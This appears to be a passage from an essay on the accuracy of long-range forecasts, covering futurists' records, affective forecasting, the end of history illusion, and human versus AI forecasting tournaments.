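All three writers did worse at predicting the effects of technology than at predicting technology itself. This fits the suspicion that social change is harder to foresee, though the social predictions may have been bolder. We can't tell from this comparison how well the writers foresaw changes in norms or family life, because the last column combines culture with economics and Arb dropped every prediction unrelated to technology. A forecast that fewer people would marry, for example, would appear only if the writer had linked it to technology. The list from *The Year 2000* doesn't help answer this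 question either.

Being right half the time can be impressive if the predictions are specific. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. Someone guessing at random what phones might do would rarely have picked that. Karnofsky thinks the three writers did about as well as one would expect from thoughtful people making casual guesses. That seems fair, although nobody recorded what other informed people expected at the time, so there is no standard to judge the writers by. The pandemic tournaments had such a standard, and this difference makes it hard to say whether people forecast better over one year or over thirty.

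In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast changes in both circumstances and norms. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and income per person in Britain and the United States had already more than quadrupled by 2010. He also expected people to work perhaps 15 hours a week and to come to see the love of money for its own sake as a slightly disgusting illness. Working hours did fall, but far less than he predicted, and most full-time employees still work more than 30 hours a week. Admiration for the rich has not noticeably declined. This is a single, much-quoted example, but it is a reason to doubt forecasts that abundance will change attitudes to work, because Keynes reasoned the same way and was right about the abundance.

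### How generous scoring flatters forecasters

Estimates of a forecaster's accuracy can vary widely depending on who does the scoring. In 1999 Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009, and he later judged 78% of them entirely correct. Karnofsky reports that outside assessors found about as many of his predictions for 2009 false or weakly false as true or weakly true. Among his predictions for 2019, the false outnumbered the true by almost three to one. Dan Luu, a programmer who has compared the records of several futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

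How accurate forecasts seem depends on what counts as a success. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by the novelist H. G. Wells were at least partly right. This is a lenient test, because a prediction with several parts can pass it while being wrong about the part that mattered. Wells's score would be lower if every part of a prediction had to be true.

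Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to judge. One innovation Kahn and Wiener forecast was "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Albright's judges disagreed about it more than about most others, which is unsurprising because a new exercise class might satisfy it. Arb's scorers at first credited Heinlein with predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. They decided to change this to "ambiguous" after a reader argued that the prediction meant a central computer actively controlling the planes, and so had not come true.

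Predictions about human nature are especially prone to vagueness. "People will relate to each other differently" and "people will still care about love" could hardly fail to come true over a century.

Selective recall also distorts the record of past forecasts. People remember Asimov's prediction about phones and forget his prediction that ground vehicles would float a foot or two above the road. Futurists tend to retell their successes, and Luu observes that those with poor records often advertise a few vague hits and ignore their errors. A fair test needs a complete list of predictions and a scoring rule fixed in advance.

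*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* is a good model for testing forecasts about norms. The researchers published forecasts for 102 moral opinions that a national survey regularly measures. They registered beforehand how they would calculate the error and which simpler forecasts theirs had to beat, including one that extended past trends. This method works because the survey had asked Americans the same questions for decades. No survey yet tracks whether people would edit their emotions, so anyone forecasting that has no trend to extend.

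### Predicting one's own feelings

People would decide what to accept from a Friendly AI partly by predicting how it would make them feel. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasting. People usually know whether an event will please or upset them, but they often exaggerate how strongly they will feel and for how long.

In *Location, Location, Location* (2003), Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied Harvard students whom the university had assigned at random to halls of residence. Beforehand, the students expected to be much happier in some halls than in others. A year later, those in the desirable halls were about as happy as those in the undesirable ones. The students had apparently thought mostly about what differed between the halls, such as the buildings and their location, and less about what was similar everywhere, such as living among friends. Someone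 picturing life under a Friendly AI could easily make the same mistake by concentrating on the robots and overlooking things that would stay the same, such as their family relationships.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that psychologists had exaggerated how badly people predict their feelings. In many studies, people predicted how they would feel *about* an event and later reported how they felt *in general*. A woman may correctly predict that losing an election will make her miserable whenever she thinks of it, and still be cheerful when she is thinking about something else. When the later question was about the event, people's predictions were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people also overestimate their feelings in studies that word both questions the same way. The size of the error is therefore in doubt, but both sides agree that people can often predict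 whether an event will feel good or bad.

Asking someone who has had an experience can be a better guide to it than imagining it. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2009, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Their predictions were more accurate if they had seen another woman's rating of the man than if they had seen his photograph and profile, yet most of them thought the profile would be the better guide. This supports those critics of L. A. Paul who think a couple can learn about parenthood from other parents. The finding may not extend to a new emotion, though, because the emotion might change the person reporting on it, whereas a speed date rarely changes anyone's taste in men.

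### The end of history illusion

People may also misjudge how much they themselves will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, since both covered the decade between 30 and 40.

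At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. This was true of personality, basic values such as security and success, and preferences such as a favourite kind of music. One possible explanation was that people knew they would change but could not say how. The researchers therefore asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking for details. The gap remained, so people seem to underestimate how much they will change, rather than just being unsure in what way.

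The mistake can cost money. On average, people said they would pay $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

The older group may have remembered wrongly. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticised the study for relying on memories instead of measurements of actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this with a separate survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely each person's two sets of answers agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement.

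| Personality scores compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Measured twice, about ten years apart | 0.52 |
| Present, and as remembered from ten years ago | 0.51 |
| Present, and as predicted for ten years ahead | 0.65 |

Remembered change was about as large as measured change, and predicted change was smaller. This is some evidence that people underestimate how much they will change, but it isn't decisive. The two surveys used different questionnaires, and part of the measured change must be noise, because people's answers vary from day to day even when their personalities don't. Describing your present and future selves in one sitting doesn't add that noise, so the two descriptions will be more alike whether or not you underestimate how much you will change.

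Following the same people over time is a better test. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used data on 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10 three times, about nine years apart. The second time, they also predicted what their rating would be in ten years. On average they predicted 8.20 and later reported 7.94. Younger people expected too much improvement and older people too much decline, so Harris and Busseri concluded that most people either predict accurately or expect too much change.

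Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson analysed the same data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and reached the opposite conclusion. Busseri and Harris (2020) explained in their reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, that the two teams had measured change differently. In an invented example, Ann and Bill both rate their lives 7 and expect to reach 8. Ann reaches 9, and Bill falls to 5. Each expected to move 1 point and moved 2, so both underestimated how much they would change. But their average rating stayed at 7 when they had expected it to rise to 8, so together they overestimated how much they would improve.

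The real data show the same pattern. People expected to move by an average of 0.82 points, up or down, and actually moved by 0.97. Of these people, 38% were right about the amount of change, 36% had the illusion, expecting too little, and 26% expected too much. Here too, some of the difference may be noise.

Life satisfaction also differs from personality and values, because people know their luck may change but may find it harder to imagine wanting different things. They probably do underestimate how much their preferences will shift, though by less than the name "end of history" suggests. If so, someone who says in a survey today that they would never edit their jealousy is more likely than they think to feel differently in twenty years. The finding doesn't show whether they would then want less jealousy or more.

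### Forecasts about AI, and by AI

Forecasters have made large mistakes about AI in both directions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More recently, people have tended to expect too little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said about 9% and the superforecasters about 2%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated progress on other tests of AI, which matters because one unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecaster.

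The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) gives an example of AI progress overtaking a considered forecast within months. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. The new forecast may be wrong too, and it doesn't cover whether people will be kinder or lonelier.

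Some panels have begun to ask how AI will change people, with questions precise enough to score. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of several hundred experts. Their median forecast was that 15% of American adults would use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, and 30% by 2040. These forecasters gave a number and a date, whereas the experts in Elon University's surveys judged whether traits such as empathy would get better or worse. It is too early to know how accurate the forecasts are. They also concern behaviour, and people could use AI companions every day without feeling any differently about their friends.

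Tournaments on world affairs show that people can improve at forecasting. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes competitions that the US intelligence community ran between 2011 and 2015, with hundreds of questions on topics such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. The organisers used Brier scores, where lower is better. In the simplest version, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. One team, the Good Judgment Project, found several ways to make volunteers more accurate.

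AI systems now compete with human forecasters on questions of this kind. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best AI model, GPT-4.5, on its test ForecastBench, with an average Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. The models had already overtaken the typical member of the public, and at their rate of improvement the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.5, so its score is a poor guide to how well AI can forecast now.

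Most questions on forecasting tests have an answer within months, and many concern prices or other figures with a long history. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that a person or machine can foresee norms decades ahead. Superforecasters improve through practice and correction, but nobody can become good at long-range forecasts this way because each one takes decades to check.

AI may be more useful for predicting how people respond to a particular change. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments and asked it to predict the results. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. They were about as accurate for unpublished experiments, so it can't have been reproducing published results. But it tended to exaggerate the size of the effects, as the psychologists had done in the pandemic. Most of these experiments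 tested how a short text changed people's answers to a few questions. An AI that can predict this might in time predict how people would respond to an offer to edit their jealousy. But it would have no earlier experiment to learn from, and researchers couldn't check its prediction until some people had accepted.
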